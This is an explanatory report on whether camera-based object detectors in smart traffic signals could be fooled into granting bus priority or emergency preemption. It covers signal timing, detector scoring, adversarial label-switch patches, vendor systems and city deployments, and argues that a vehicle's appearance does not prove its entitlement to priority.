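# Security of smart traffic systems that rely on camera-based object detection: the threat of manipulated vehicle classification

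## Traffic signals, cameras and object detectors

A traffic signal gives separate turns to streams of traffic that could otherwise collide at a junction. The lights can follow a fixed schedule, but most engineers prefer to time them according to who is waiting. For decades, they detected waiting traffic mainly with wire loops under the road surface, which register the metal of a vehicle above them. Some junctions now use cameras and an object detector instead. An object detector is a model that draws a box around each object in an image and gives the box a score and a class, such as car, bus, truck or ambulance.

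Camera systems are attractive for more than counting cars because they label each vehicle with a class, which a loop does not. *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (Shapira, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) describes "smart traffic systems" that use detected objects to control the lights, so that public transport and emergency vehicles can go first. This creates a security problem, because a vehicle assigned the wrong class can get a green light meant for another kind of vehicle. Misclassification can result from ordinary error or from manipulation. Shapira and colleagues printed a pattern that made a detector classify a toy car as a bus. How much this matters depends on how much a vehicle's class can influence the signal, and most of the mechanisms that control signals are older than the cameras.

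### From camera to green light

When a car on a side street approaches a red light, a camera above the junction films it and sends frames to a computer in the camera housing or in a roadside cabinet. An object detector processes each frame separately. For this car, it returns a bounding box, the class "car" and a confidence score, such as 0.9. It does not link the boxes from one frame to the next.

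A separate program, the tracker, compares boxes in successive frames, joins those that fit the motion of a single vehicle, and gives that vehicle an identity number. This lets the system keep track of a car when the detector misses it in one frame. A wrong label in one frame need not change the vehicle's class either, though that depends on how the software combines labels over time.

An engineer marks a detection zone on the camera's view, often a length of lane just before the stop line. When the tracked box enters the zone, the system places a call for service with the signal controller, the roadside computer that decides which movements get green and for how long. An ordinary call indicates only that someone wants this movement, and Balke, Sunkari and colleagues (2023) note in *Traffic Signal Program Handbook* that buses and trucks use the same call as cars. The controller then ends the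 main road's green, runs through yellow and red, and turns the side street green through the load switches, the cabinet components that drive the lamps.

Older video detection systems skip the classification step. They register a change of contrast inside the detection zone, so an attacker has no vehicle class to falsify.

### Fixed-time, actuated and adaptive control

Traffic signals operate in phases. The *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the US Federal Highway Administration's national manual on traffic control devices, defines a phase as the right-of-way, yellow and red clearance intervals for one traffic movement or a combination of movements. A cycle is one full round of the phases.

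Under fixed-time control ("pretimed" in the manual), no phase depends on detection. The side street might get 20 seconds in every 90 whether or not anyone is there. Under actuated control, all phases respond to calls at a full-actuated signal, but only some do at a semi-actuated one. A typical semi-actuated signal stays green on the main road and serves the side street only when a call comes in.

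An actuated green has a minimum and a maximum length. The minimum is often 4 to 10 seconds on a side street and 15 or more on a main road. After that, each new vehicle in the detection zone restarts a short timer of perhaps 3 seconds. The phase ends when the timer runs out, or when the green reaches its maximum while traffic waits elsewhere.

Adaptive control adjusts the division of green time as traffic changes. This requires more detailed data than a simple call. According to Balke and colleagues, detection at this level includes counting vehicles, monitoring the growth of congestion and measuring how smoothly traffic progresses.

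A false vehicle class can have a significant effect only where engineers have set up special treatment for particular kinds of vehicle. It changes nothing at a fixed-time signal. At an ordinary actuated signal, a car classified as a bus places the same call it would have placed as a car. At an adaptive signal, the false class may distort a count slightly, or have a larger effect if the software gives buses extra weight.

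### Clearance times and the conflict monitor

A signal that gives certain vehicles special treatment must still run the intervals that keep crossing traffic apart. Yellow warns drivers that their permission to proceed is ending. The red clearance interval, or all-red, follows the yellow and gives vehicles already in the junction time to leave before the next conflicting green.

Under Wisconsin DOT's *Highway Traffic Signals*, the state's edition of the national rules on signals, a yellow light should last between 3 and 6 seconds, with longer values for faster roads. A red clearance should normally not exceed 6 seconds. Engineers set both in advance. The yellow may not vary from one cycle to the next within a timing plan. A signal may extend the red clearance when a detector predicts that a driver is about to run the light, but generally may not shorten it.

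Neither the yellow interval nor the red clearance may be cut when a signal responds to an emergency vehicle or a bus. Under the one exception in the Wisconsin rules, a signal moving into preemption may omit the red clearance if it returns to the same green it has just ended. Otherwise, a request can change which movement gets the next green, and when, but it cannot legitimately remove the gap between conflicting greens.

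Controllers can malfunction, so the cabinet also contains a conflict monitor (or malfunction management unit), a separate safety device that switches the signals to a safe flashing mode if conflicting movements would get green together. FHWA's definition of the device also covers improper operating voltages. In Texas, according to TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*, a malfunction should bring all-red flash, which drivers treat like a stop sign. Wisconsin DOT requires an independent flasher that keeps the signals flashing even if someone removes the controller. According to Jefferson County's *Is it possible for two conflicting directions of traffic*, the signals keep flashing until a technician repairs the fault.

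Some conflict monitors also check timing. Technicians following the City of Toronto's *Maintenance Recommendation for Conflict Monitor Check Procedure* (2012) step the controller rapidly through amber and red to test the minimum-clearance feature on monitors that have it.

These safeguards protect against dangerous combinations of lights, but not against a legal sequence that serves the wrong vehicle. If a car registers as a bus and the controller holds the green for ten extra seconds, the conflict monitor does not respond, because no two conflicting greens appear and every yellow has its proper length.

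### Preemption and priority

Preemption interrupts the normal signal plan for an emergency vehicle or a train. Priority adjusts the plan within its normal limits, for example by holding a green a few seconds longer for a bus. People often use the two words loosely, and FHWA's formal definitions do not clarify the difference much. FHWA defines preemption as the transfer of normal operation "to a special control mode of operation", and priority control as a means by which road users obtain or modify the assignment of right-of-way. The Institute of Transportation Engineers' training course *Preemption and Priority* (2022) makes a more useful distinction, describing priority as a temporary change to the timing without the interruption that preemption causes.

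If a fire engine approaches a junction while the cross street has green and a request reaches the controller, by radio or coded light for instance, the controller leaves its normal cycle. It ends the cross street's green, runs the yellow and any red clearance, and gives the fire engine a green. It may skip the phase for drivers waiting to turn left. The Wisconsin rules also let the signal shorten or omit both the walk interval and the flashing "don't walk" interval during the transition into preemption. Afterwards the signal has to resynchronise with its neighbours. ITE lists this, along with skipped and short phases, as the usual drawbacks.

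Suppose a bus is running three minutes late and will reach the stop line six seconds after its green is due to end. A green extension of 10 seconds, an example figure from *Transit Signal Priority* (2025) by Caltrans, California's transport department, would let the bus through and make the side street wait a little longer. If the bus were instead due to arrive on red, the controller could shorten the conflicting phases and start its green early. Caltrans considers the extension better because it saves more delay.

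Priority has tighter limits than preemption. The Wisconsin rules forbid shortening the flashing "don't walk" interval under priority and require the walk interval to keep its minimum length. Caltrans adds that practitioners prefer to reserve priority for buses behind schedule, and that under California's manual a signal should not grant it more than once every other cycle. These limits cap what a false bus could gain at a junction that enforces them. The cap would be much higher for a false ambulance at a junction with camera-triggered preemption.

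### When requests compete

Two requests can arrive at the same time, so they must be ranked in advance. Wisconsin DOT recommends putting trains first, then boats, then fire engines and ambulances, then police cars, then light rail, and then buses. The general principle is that vehicles that are harder to control go first.

TxDOT's *Preemption by Emergency Vehicles* states that in Texas, railroad preemption always overrides emergency-vehicle preemption, even where one junction has equipment for both. Federal Railroad Administration guidance likewise says that railroad preemption should always keep the highest priority. Unlike a fire engine, a train cannot stop quickly, so the signal has to give any cars standing on the tracks time to clear the crossing before the train arrives.

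Agencies can also rank buses against each other. Caltrans describes the NTCIP 1211 standard, in which each priority request carries a vehicle class and a level within that class, and lower numbers take precedence. For example, trains might be class one and buses class five, with express buses at level one and local buses at level five. The agency assigns this class as a rank, and it is unrelated to the class an object detector reports unless someone connects the two.

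### Boxes, scores and thresholds

An object detector first produces many overlapping guesses for a single car, and two simple filters then reduce them to the boxes seen in demonstration videos. The YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of detectors, which Shapira and colleagues attacked, works this way.

For an image of a given size, YOLO produces a fixed number of candidates. Each candidate has three parts:

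- the coordinates of a box
- an objectness score, which expresses the model's confidence that the box contains any object at all
- a set of class scores, one per class, which express its confidence in each class on the assumption that an object is there

Multiplying the last two gives the confidence for a class:

confidence in class *i* = Pr(object) × Pr(class *i* | object)

The software first discards every candidate whose highest product falls below a threshold. The common default is 0.25 for the models that Shapira and colleagues used. Lowering the threshold lets through more false detections, while raising it makes the software miss more small or distant vehicles.

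Several candidate boxes for the same car usually pass the first filter, so the second, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates. It measures how much two boxes overlap by their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 80 high, and one is shifted 10 pixels to the right of the other, they share 90 × 80 = 7,200 square pixels and together cover 8,800, so their IoU is about 0.82. When the IoU is above a limit, usually 0.45, the software keeps the box with the higher confidence and deletes the other.

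In the standard procedure, one candidate box can suppress another only if both have the same class. A pedestrian standing in front of a bus, or a rider on a bicycle, can produce two heavily overlapping boxes that are both correct, so suppression across classes could discard the detection of a real person.

### How one vehicle becomes both car and bus

The restriction has a side effect, which can be shown by applying the procedure above to invented numbers. Suppose a detector returns four candidates for one car, all with nearly the same box, so that every pair has an IoU well above 0.45.

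| Candidate | Objectness | Car score | Bus score | Best product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | car, 0.72 | stays |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | car, 0.56 | deleted as a duplicate of A |
| C | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.60 | bus, 0.48 | stays |
| D | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | car, 0.18 | below the 0.25 threshold |

Candidate D fails the threshold. A and B are both labelled as cars, so suppression removes the weaker one. C overlaps A as closely as B does, but it is labelled as a bus, so the software never compares it with A. The output is a car at 0.72 and a bus at 0.48 in the same place, an error called double detection, in which one vehicle is reported as two classes.

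If a detector labels the same vehicle as both a car and, with less confidence, a bus, the signal's response depends on the software that processes those labels. A rule that keeps only the most confident class for each vehicle would treat it as a car, while a rule that checks for any bus in the zone would find one. A detector's error rate therefore can't be used to work out how often a signal would respond unless the rule is also known.

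### Why a computed pattern can change the class

A detector calculates its scores from the brightness and colour of pixels. Anyone with a copy of the model can work out which small change to each pixel would raise the bus score or lower the car score. Together, thousands of these changes can make the detector classify a car as a bus. The altered image need not look like a bus to a person, because the changes are chosen for their effect on the scores.

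An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to make a vision model err when it appears in the image. It changes only one area of the image, but strongly enough that the effect survives printing. Many earlier patches were designed to hide an object, such as a person, from the detector. With a label-switch patch, the detector still finds the object but assigns it a class the attacker chose.

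That second aim is hard to achieve, as the table shows, because the detector still reports a car if even one confident "car" candidate remains on the vehicle, whether or not it also reports a bus. To make the detector report only a bus, the pattern must change practically every candidate that would pass the threshold, in frame after frame, while the car moves and its image grows.

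## Where a vehicle's class already changes the signals

A car that a camera misclassifies as a bus or fire engine can gain priority at a junction only if the signal uses the camera's classification to grant it. Many junctions have cameras, and many give priority to buses or preemption to fire engines, but the cameras are usually separate from the systems that do this.

| Trigger | What the vehicle must carry | What a false class could achieve |
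|---|---|---|
| A camera's count of vehicles | Nothing | Very little, since a false bus still counts as one vehicle |
| A class reported by a camera | Nothing | Priority meant for another kind of vehicle |
| The sound of a siren | A siren | Nothing |
| A message from a transmitter, a GPS unit or a cloud service | Equipment that sends a request or the vehicle's position | Nothing |

One junction can combine several triggers. A junction in the Indian city of Udaipur uses cameras to measure traffic and sound sensors to pick up sirens, according to NDTV's *This Rajasthan City Has Launched AI-Powered Traffic System To Cut Congestion* (2025).

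### Cameras that only count

Most of the cameras above traffic signals keep traffic flowing, either by sending information to human monitors or by feeding it to an automated system that changes the lights (Bea, 2026, *Those white cameras mounted above traffic lights serve a little-known purpose*).

Video detection is also very common in the United States. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS Technologies at Signalized Intersections* (2025) presents a 2023 survey of agencies that run traffic signals, in which 78% of 221 state highway districts used video detection at junctions and 82% used wire loops. The survey does not separate object detectors from older systems that register a change of contrast, so many of these districts may have no camera that can tell a bus from a car.

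Nagpur, in central India, is installing 171 smart signals that change according to the number of vehicles at the junction. *Red or Green?* (Mewar, 2026) reported in June that the equipment was working at 52 junctions, although many of them still ran as ordinary signals and some flashed yellow at the request of the traffic police. The city expected to connect the first 35 to a control centre from July.

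In a pilot at ten junctions in Nagpur, cameras detected speeding vehicles, riders without helmets and improper number plates. These detections were for enforcement, and Mewar describes no link between a vehicle's class and the green time it receives.

The Udaipur pilot, at the Fatehpura junction, works similarly. It measures how heavy the traffic is in each lane and gives an empty lane only a few seconds of green. In either city, a car misclassified as a bus would still count as one vehicle in the queue.

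### Bus priority without equipment on the bus

Conventional bus priority requires equipment at the junction and on every bus. An older comparison, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Transit signal priority detection systems range from $2,500 to $40,000 per intersection*, put the cost per bus at $50 to $2,500 across systems using optical emitters, radio tags, loops that pick up a transmitter on the bus, GPS receivers and wireless networks. A camera that recognises buses avoids the cost per bus, which matters to a city with a large fleet. It also removes the device that would identify the vehicle requesting priority.

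NoTraffic, a company that sells sensors and software for traffic signals, offers this kind of priority. Its sensor combines a video camera with radar and tracks each road user along the whole approach to the junction. Its classes include car, bus and truck, and customers can add their own. NoTraffic's product flyer lists "Vision-based Transit Signal Priority", which detects and favours buses "without the need for additional fleet hardware".

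NoTraffic describes its bus priority as "Vision and/or V2X controlled". V2X ("vehicle-to-everything") means radio messages between vehicles and roadside equipment. A city can therefore rely on vision alone, so that detecting a bus produces an input to the signal controller without any message from the bus. The company also offers to switch priority off in light traffic and make it more aggressive in heavy traffic, so a vehicle misclassified as a bus would gain most when the roads were busiest.

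This is the clearest commercial example of the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues had in mind. Its radar measures range and speed, and those readings might conflict with the output of a fooled camera, but the flyer does not explain which sensor determines the class when they disagree. The flyer also names no junction that runs vision-based priority, so it shows that cities can buy such a system but not that a particular city depends on one.

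VivaCity, which supplies camera sensors to local authorities in Britain and abroad, gives operators more explicit control over classes. According to VivaCity, its sensors classify road users up to 100 metres away and work with signal controllers from three manufacturers. Operators can set "class-specific demands" to favour certain vehicles, such as buses or slow-moving goods vehicles. ("Demand" is the British term for a call.)

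Unlike an ordinary call, a class-specific demand reaches the controller only when the sensor reports a chosen class, such as a bus. The controller can therefore treat the demand as a request from a bus. If the sensor labels a car as a bus, the car triggers a demand meant only for buses. The controller cannot check the label because it receives only the demand, not the image.

### Leeds and Cambridge

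Traffic Technology Today reported that the English city of Leeds had installed over 180 VivaCity sensors at 25 sites, and *VivaCity AI signal control tech set for multiple detection zones* (Hill, 2023) gave the same figures in March 2023. The sensors detect buses, cyclists, pedestrians and other road users, and send data to the council's existing signal control system.

In 2023, Leeds had cameras that recognised buses and a way to pass that information to the signals, but the published accounts do not establish that a bus label was already changing the lights. The launch report in Traffic Technology Today describes the sensors as "highly effective for improving bus journeys". Joel Dodsworth, the council's urban traffic control manager, was more cautious in the same report. He saw "real potential" because the technology "will enable us to prioritise buses at junctions more effectively", which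 suggests that bus priority was still planned.

Cyclists may be a better example of a class that affects signals today. The sensors can detect a cyclist up to 70 metres from a crossing and arrange a green signal for the cyclist's arrival. Like bus priority, this depends on the class, but an attacker has less to gain from faking it, because anyone can make the same request at a crossing with a push button.

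In December 2020, local leaders in Cambridge approved a different use of the same sensors, a pilot in which a machine-learning system controlled the signals directly. According to Connecting Cambridgeshire, the county's digital programme, the system received speeds, journey times, queue lengths and traffic counts by class. One aim was to learn how a city could favour sustainable transport in practice. The system, which had earlier been trialled at 15 junctions in Greater Manchester, managed congestion as well as the existing control software.

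In a system like Cambridge's, the effect of wrongly labeling a vehicle as a bus is hard to predict because a learning algorithm combines the vehicle's class with many other inputs. A single false label might change the algorithm's decision or make no difference. The effect is more predictable when an engineer sets a class-specific demand, because the engineer knows what a bus label will do.

### What the accuracy figures measure

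NoTraffic's flyer gives a detection accuracy of 99.5% but does not name anyone who checked it. VivaCity gives a classification accuracy of at least 97% and states that Transport for London validated it. Validation by a public body carries more weight than a vendor's own test. The two figures also measure different things, because a sensor can detect a vehicle and still assign it the wrong class.

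Overall accuracy, even when well tested, is a poor measure of how reliably a sensor identifies buses for signal priority, because buses are a small share of traffic. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass a sensor and 20 of them are buses. If the sensor recognises every bus but also labels 30 cars as buses, it is 97% accurate, yet more than half of the vehicles it labels as buses are cars. A sensor that labelled all 20 buses as cars and got everything else right would be 98% accurate.

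To judge how often a signal would respond to the wrong vehicle, a city needs to know how many other vehicles the sensor labels as buses. Neither vendor's headline figure provides this. A sensor that rarely makes errors in an accuracy test on ordinary traffic may also still fail when someone has designed a pattern to fool it.

### The Pittsburgh bus recogniser

Mahendran, Smith and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University wanted to add bus recognition to Surtrac, an adaptive traffic signal system with a pilot site of nine junctions in Pittsburgh. Their 2014 paper, *Bus Detection for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, noted that commercial video systems at the time could count vehicles but could not tell a bus from a truck.

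The team collected images from one camera at the junction of Penn Avenue and Highland Avenue on a sunny afternoon, a rainy evening and a snowy night. They trained the recogniser on 2,714 images and tested it on 1,293 others. It compared parts of each image with a large collection of templates, rather than using a neural network as YOLO does. The researchers had trained each template to distinguish one example of a bus from everything that was not a bus.

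The unmodified method was far too slow for the roadside computer, which had to survive heat and cold in a cabinet and had a low-power processor with no graphics chip. It took almost 200 seconds per image, and the team allowed only two. Because the camera never moved, the researchers could crop the picture to the relevant lane and look for buses that appeared small only in the distance and ones that appeared large only close by. These and other shortcuts cut the time to 4.3 seconds, and using fewer templates reduced it to 1.4.

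Mahendran and colleagues measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more of the buses and raises fewer false alarms. The 4.3-second version scored 0.98 for buses near the junction but only 0.59 for those farther away. The report's summary calls the 0.98 score "near 100% accuracy", but this version was too slow for the planned system. The faster version, which the team chose, scored between 0.92 and 0.97 near the junction, depending on the weather. Its mistakes included labelling pairs of cars, and occasionally trucks, as buses.

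The team's first planned use concerned buses that stop to pick up passengers, which can block the lane behind them and waste the green. The researchers proposed delaying the green for that approach and serving the cross street in the meantime, so a vehicle misclassified as a stopped bus would have lost green time. In a simulation with 20 buses an hour, the delay reduced average vehicle travel times by 3 to 6%. The simulation assumed that the system would detect every stopped bus within two seconds, so the result does not account for recognition errors.

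The planned system would also have required repeated detections at a designated bus stop before changing the signal, so mistaking a car for a bus elsewhere on the approach would not have triggered a change. The team intended to consider bus priority later, and in January 2014 it had not yet tested the recogniser on the street.

### Buses that send their own requests

Most documented bus priority relies on information from the bus. California had nearly 500 state-run signals with active bus priority in July 2024, 78% of them in the San Francisco Bay Area. Caltrans' *Traffic Operations Manual* (2025) lists an onboard detection system as one of three components a modern priority system requires. In the simplest arrangement, the bus sends a wireless or optical request to each signal it approaches. In larger systems, a control centre tracks the buses by GPS and decides which requests to pass on.

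Salem, Oregon, uses a cloud-based transit signal priority system. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Transit Signal Priority (TSP) Deployment along Salem, Oregon's Lancaster Drive Corridor* (2026) evaluated it with data from 22 junctions and found 20% fewer late arrivals.

Orange County, California, has used both bus priority and cameras that classify traffic, but the two were not connected. The Orange County Transportation Authority's *Harbor Boulevard Pilot Innovative Transit Signal Priority Study* (2025) describes a trial at nine junctions in Fullerton. Cloud software took each bus's location from a tracking service, estimated when the bus would reach the next signal and sent a request to the controller. The average delay per signal fell by 33 to 38%.

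The same project tested lidar, radar and video systems that recognised vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The authority used them to record near misses, red-light running and other dangers, and the bus requests did not depend on them. If one of these cameras had classified a car as a bus, the error might have corrupted a safety record, but it would not have held a green light.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Placing detectors and deploying transit signal priority* (2017) lists video detection, wire loops and infrared equipment as systems that San Francisco used, or had used, to give priority to buses and light rail. Video detection can work without classifying the vehicle, though. On a track reserved for trams, a camera only has to detect that something is there.

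The city was planning to move to GPS and radio. The new system would track whether a bus was behind schedule and how full it was, and the signals could adjust the bus's priority accordingly. A camera that recognises a bus provides neither fact by itself. Agencies that want to help only late buses therefore have a practical reason, apart from security, to prefer messages from the bus.

### How emergency vehicles trigger a green

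Emergency preemption follows the same pattern. *How Do Emergency Vehicles Get Traffic Lights To Turn Green?* (Khollam, 2026) describes systems in which vehicles request a green light through transmitters, sensors and GPS. The Texas Department of Transportation lists direct wire, modulated light and radio as preemption methods.

Bengaluru has one of the larger recent systems. The city had adaptive signals at 169 junctions by April 2025, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Smart Mobility*, an article by the project's systems integrator, Arcadis. Cameras and other sensors supply the traffic data used to time the signals. The system uses GPS tracking and real-time communication to adjust the signals as ambulances and other emergency vehicles approach.

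Econolite's *City of Camarillo, CA, detection upgrade* also describes a system in which cameras detect ordinary traffic and separate devices let emergency vehicles send requests. The devices are part of the Opticom product line, which San Rafael uses at 53 junctions, according to Miovision. Opticom ranks competing requests partly by vehicle type, but the requests come from equipment in the vehicles, not from a camera's classification. Some newer projects restrict who can make a request. A pilot described by the City of Detroit (2026) authenticates requests through a cloud service, and UMTRI, a transport research institute at the University of Michigan, describes an Ann Arbor system for authorised fire vehicles.

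When sound sensors at Udaipur's Fatehpura junction detect the siren of an ambulance or fire engine, the system turns the signal green in that direction. A printed pattern would not affect this trigger, but a recorded siren might if nothing else confirmed the request.

NoTraffic's sensors could in principle trigger emergency preemption from camera images, because *How it works* lists emergency vehicles among the classes they recognise. Yet the flyer that offers bus priority by vision states only that the emergency product "receives preemption calls". NoTraffic's separate page on emergency preemption describes a connection to V2X units aboard vehicles or to the dispatch and location systems that emergency services already use. Video has a supporting role, as the system supplies a short clip of each preemption for staff to check afterwards.

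The closest example to a camera-triggered signal change is in Hull, in northern England, where fire engines leaving a station often met traffic at the next junction. The station's warning lights stopped traffic for 40 seconds, but cars were often moving again by the time the engines arrived. Hull City Council's *Innovative technology installed to support fire service response* (October 2026) announced a smart camera at that junction to work with the warning lights. The process starts when firefighters receive an alert, which puts the system into a "ready state", so making a van look like a fire engine would not be enough to start it.

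None of these cities has a documented case of a camera alone triggering emergency preemption, but such a system could exist elsewhere. Econolite, which sells traffic signal equipment, describes a general type of preemption in which roadside sensors or cameras detect the approaching vehicle and change the signals.

A camera trigger warrants caution even without deliberate deception. Ambulances are much rarer than buses, so a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. Suppose 20,000 vehicles pass a junction each day and ten of them are ambulances. If a detector mislabels one in every thousand other vehicles as an ambulance, it will report about 20 false ambulances a day, twice the number of real ones.

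An ambulance recogniser would also have to work at a distance, because the signal needs time to clear the junction before the vehicle arrives. The Pittsburgh recogniser was weakest at a distance, although modern detectors are much better. Requiring the same label over many frames could reduce false alarms, but it would use up some of the warning time. A useful test would run for weeks at a real junction and count both missed ambulances and false alarms, because a test on clear photographs of ambulances would not reveal these problems.

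### How many signals a false class could affect

No survey counts the junctions where a class reported by a camera gives a vehicle priority, but the 2023 American survey puts some limits on how common they could be. Among agencies that run signals, 16% of state districts and 7% of local agencies had bus priority, while 77% and 57% had emergency preemption. At most 2% of either group had truck priority.

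These percentages are shares of agencies, so an agency with bus priority at one junction counts the same as an agency with priority at hundreds. They also include every method of detecting a bus. Since the documented American systems mostly rely on equipment aboard the bus or on its reported location, camera-based priority is probably a small part of an already small group. Emergency preemption is much more common and would be more useful to an attacker, but the documented preemption systems depend even less on a vehicle's appearance.

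The cities mainly exposed today are therefore those that have bought vision-based bus priority or set signal demands for particular vehicle classes. Their number could grow quickly, because much of the equipment is already in place. NoTraffic advertises new functions "with no additional hardware", and VivaCity can add features to installed sensors remotely. A junction where cameras only count vehicles today could start giving priority by class after a software update and a change of settings.

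## Why looking like a priority vehicle does not prove a right to priority

A traffic signal that favours vehicles by class treats a vehicle's appearance as evidence that it is entitled to go first. This conflates appearance with identity and entitlement. Appearance is the shape, size, colours, markings and lights that the camera records. Identity is which vehicle it is, such as ambulance number 12 of the county ambulance service. Entitlement is whether that vehicle may have priority at this junction, now.

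An object detector deals only with appearance. When it reports "bus", the pixels inside the box resemble the buses in its training images, and the label means nothing more than that. This is often good enough, because most vehicles that look like city buses are city buses. It fails for each of these five vehicles:

| Vehicle | Class a good detector would report | Identity | Entitled to priority now? |
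|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance going home empty | Ambulance | A genuine ambulance | No |
| Private coach | Bus | Not part of the public bus fleet | No |
| Unmarked police car on an emergency call | Car | A genuine police car | Yes, where police have preemption |
| Retired fire engine | Fire engine | Now in private hands | No |
| Car carrying a large picture of a bus | Car, and perhaps also bus | A private car | No |

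Only the car with the picture can produce a false class. The detector classifies the other four vehicles correctly, but the signal would still give priority to three that have no right to it and ignore the one that does. A more accurate detector would not help in these four cases.

More specific vehicle classes would help a little. A city could train a detector to recognize the livery of its own buses, so that a private coach would no longer be classified as a priority vehicle. But livery doesn't distinguish a city bus driving empty to the depot from one full of passengers.

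A picture on a car can mislead a detector even if nobody intended harm. Detectors also find objects in photographs, so one may draw a separate bounding box around the coach in a coach company's advertisement on the side of a car. The box moves with the car, so a tracker may follow it as if it were a vehicle.

### Entitlement depends on local rules and on the moment

Priority depends partly on local policy. FireRescue1's *Va. city rolls out green-light technology for fire trucks, not ambulances* (2026) describes a Virginia city whose new system gives priority only to fire trucks. Emergency medical officials there argue that ambulances should have it too, to reach patients sooner and reduce the risk of crashes. Under that policy, an ambulance with its siren on has no right to a green light from the system, although it might have one in another city and a detector would report the same class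 in both.

State laws also distinguish between a person's role and what that person may do at a given time. The Ohio Revised Code's *Portable preemption signal devices prohibited* bans portable devices that change traffic signals, but lets peace officers, state troopers and people in certain public safety vehicles possess one at any time. They may use it only when responding to an emergency call, so an officer driving home may carry the device but not use it.

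The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0081* applies a similar test to the emergency lights on some rescue vehicles. Drivers may switch them on only when answering an emergency call or carrying the sick or injured, so flashing lights are better evidence of a right to priority than a vehicle's paint. An ambulance going home empty should have its lights off, and a camera system that checked for lit beacons as well as an ambulance's shape would correctly give it no priority.

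Lights could also help the software identify the unmarked police car. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0667*, drivers must yield to a police vehicle that is lawfully using a siren or lights, however the car is painted. The software would need several frames to recognise flashing lights, because they are dark part of the time.

Yet lights are also part of a vehicle's appearance, and people without any authority can fit them. A police officer in Concord, North Carolina, stopped a 19-year-old after seeing him use a blue strobe light and drive through a red signal, according to the Salisbury Post's *Blue light attracts officer's attention* (2009). The charges included possessing and operating blue lights.

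Genuine police officers can also use their equipment without a good reason, and a dispute in Las Vegas shows how hard this is to check. Traffic officials could count how often vehicles preempted the signals but could not tell which vehicles did it, so they wanted each vehicle to send its own code. The police department preferred one code for its whole fleet of more than 1,000 patrol cars. In the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Some abuse system for changing traffic lights*, people in the transit business suggested that the police did not want anyone to track which cars were using lights and sirens. The police denied this and said matching codes to cars after every repair would be a burden.

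A fleet code would have shown that a request came from a police car, and individual codes would have shown which one. Neither would have shown whether the officer was on a call. Someone has to compare the request with the dispatcher's records to find that out.

### Five sources of a wrong request

The system can give priority to the wrong vehicle even when nobody is attacking it. For example, if it misclassifies a white delivery van with coloured stripes as an ambulance, the lights will change for the van.

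A vehicle that imitates a priority vehicle with paint or lights would fool people as well as cameras. If someone paints a van to look like an ambulance, the detector labels it incorrectly, but a bystander would make the same mistake. The van also misleads other drivers, who may pull over for it, and perhaps the police.

A computed pattern affects the model but does not convince people. Anyone looking at the toy car in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues would have seen a car with a printed pattern on it. A police officer might let a convincing fake ambulance pass, but could see at once that a vehicle carrying a strange printed sheet was not a bus, even if the officer had no idea what the sheet was for.

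Forged messages bypass the camera. Trend Micro's *Single Connected Car Can Trick Smart Traffic Lights Into Causing Intersection Clogging* describes research at the University of Michigan on traffic lights that receive radio data from vehicles. One car sending false data could make the system register congestion that did not exist. Checking the sender's identity would not expose the false data if the owner of a genuine connected car had altered it.

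An attacker inside the network could replace the camera's images before they reach the detector, or change the label after the detector has produced it. The vehicle's actual appearance would then not matter. In *Green Lights Forever*, Ghena, Beyer and colleagues (2014) examined a networked signal system in use in the United States. They found security flaws, which they blamed on systemic failures by the system's designers, and built attacks that exploited those flaws. An intruder with deep access to a signal network has little reason to manipulate vehicle classes, because the signals themselves are a more direct target.

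### The argument in four premises

The worry about cameras that grant priority rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The signal acts on a class that a detector reports.
2. The class comes from the vehicle's appearance.
3. A person with no entitlement can give a vehicle that appearance.
4. Nothing else checks the request before the signal acts on it.

If all four premises are true of the same junction, a person with no right to priority can get it there. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise, and there are objections to each.

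Most signals with emergency preemption respond to requests from equipment rather than to a reported vehicle class. TxDOT normally expects the agency that wants preemption to supply the extra hardware. The City of Kyle's *Kyle Police Department Deploys Opticom Traffic Signal Preemption Technology* describes a newer arrangement in Texas, in which a cloud platform determines a police vehicle's status and sends requests to the junctions, with no described step that depends on how the car looks.

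This objection greatly reduces the number of places where the argument applies, but does not refute it, because the premise is true of junctions where an engineer has set a demand that only buses trigger. A city can check its own settings to see which kind of junction it has.

Classification need not depend on appearance alone. Some sensors include radar, and software that has the camera's height and angle can estimate a vehicle's length. A city bus is often about 12 metres long and a car 4 or 5. A printed pattern changes the colour of part of a car but not its length, so a system that required a plausible length would be harder to fool with one. The private coach would still pass because it is as long as a bus and looks like one.

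Whether someone with no right to priority can produce the right appearance depends on how much effort they will make. Buying a used coach or a retired fire engine would work, but it is far too much trouble to save a minute on the drive to work. A computed pattern is more worrying because it might be cheap and fit an ordinary car. Doubts about whether the attack would work are much stronger here, however, because success with a toy car does not establish success on a road. A useful pattern would have to work at changing distances and angles, in sun and rain, and on a model whose details the attacker may not know.

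The argument assumes that nothing else checks the request for priority, and this is the assumption a city can most easily make false by adding a check. In Hull, for example, the fire station's system starts only after firefighters receive an alert. Even with a simpler system, the signal's records could help police identify a driver who keeps getting green lights, but only after the lights have changed and only if someone reads the records.

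The argument needs all four premises, but they are not independent, so they are more likely to all be true at one junction than their separate probabilities suggest. Vision-based bus priority does away with the equipment on the bus that could have supplied a second check. A city that buys such a system makes the first premise true, and is therefore more likely than other cities to make the last one true as well.

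### Rare classes are hard even without an attacker

Suppose 100,000 vehicles pass a junction and 20 of them are emergency vehicles. The detector recognises 95% of the emergency vehicles and misreads 0.1% of all other vehicles as emergency vehicles. Even with these low error rates, it produces 19 correct detections and about 100 false ones, so roughly five out of six detections are wrong.

With the same two rates applied to a class a hundred times as common, almost every call is right:

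| | Emergency vehicles | Buses |
|---|---|---|
| Number in 100,000 vehicles | 20 | 2,000 |
| True calls (95% of them) | 19 | 1,900 |
| False calls (0.1% of the rest) | 100 | 98 |
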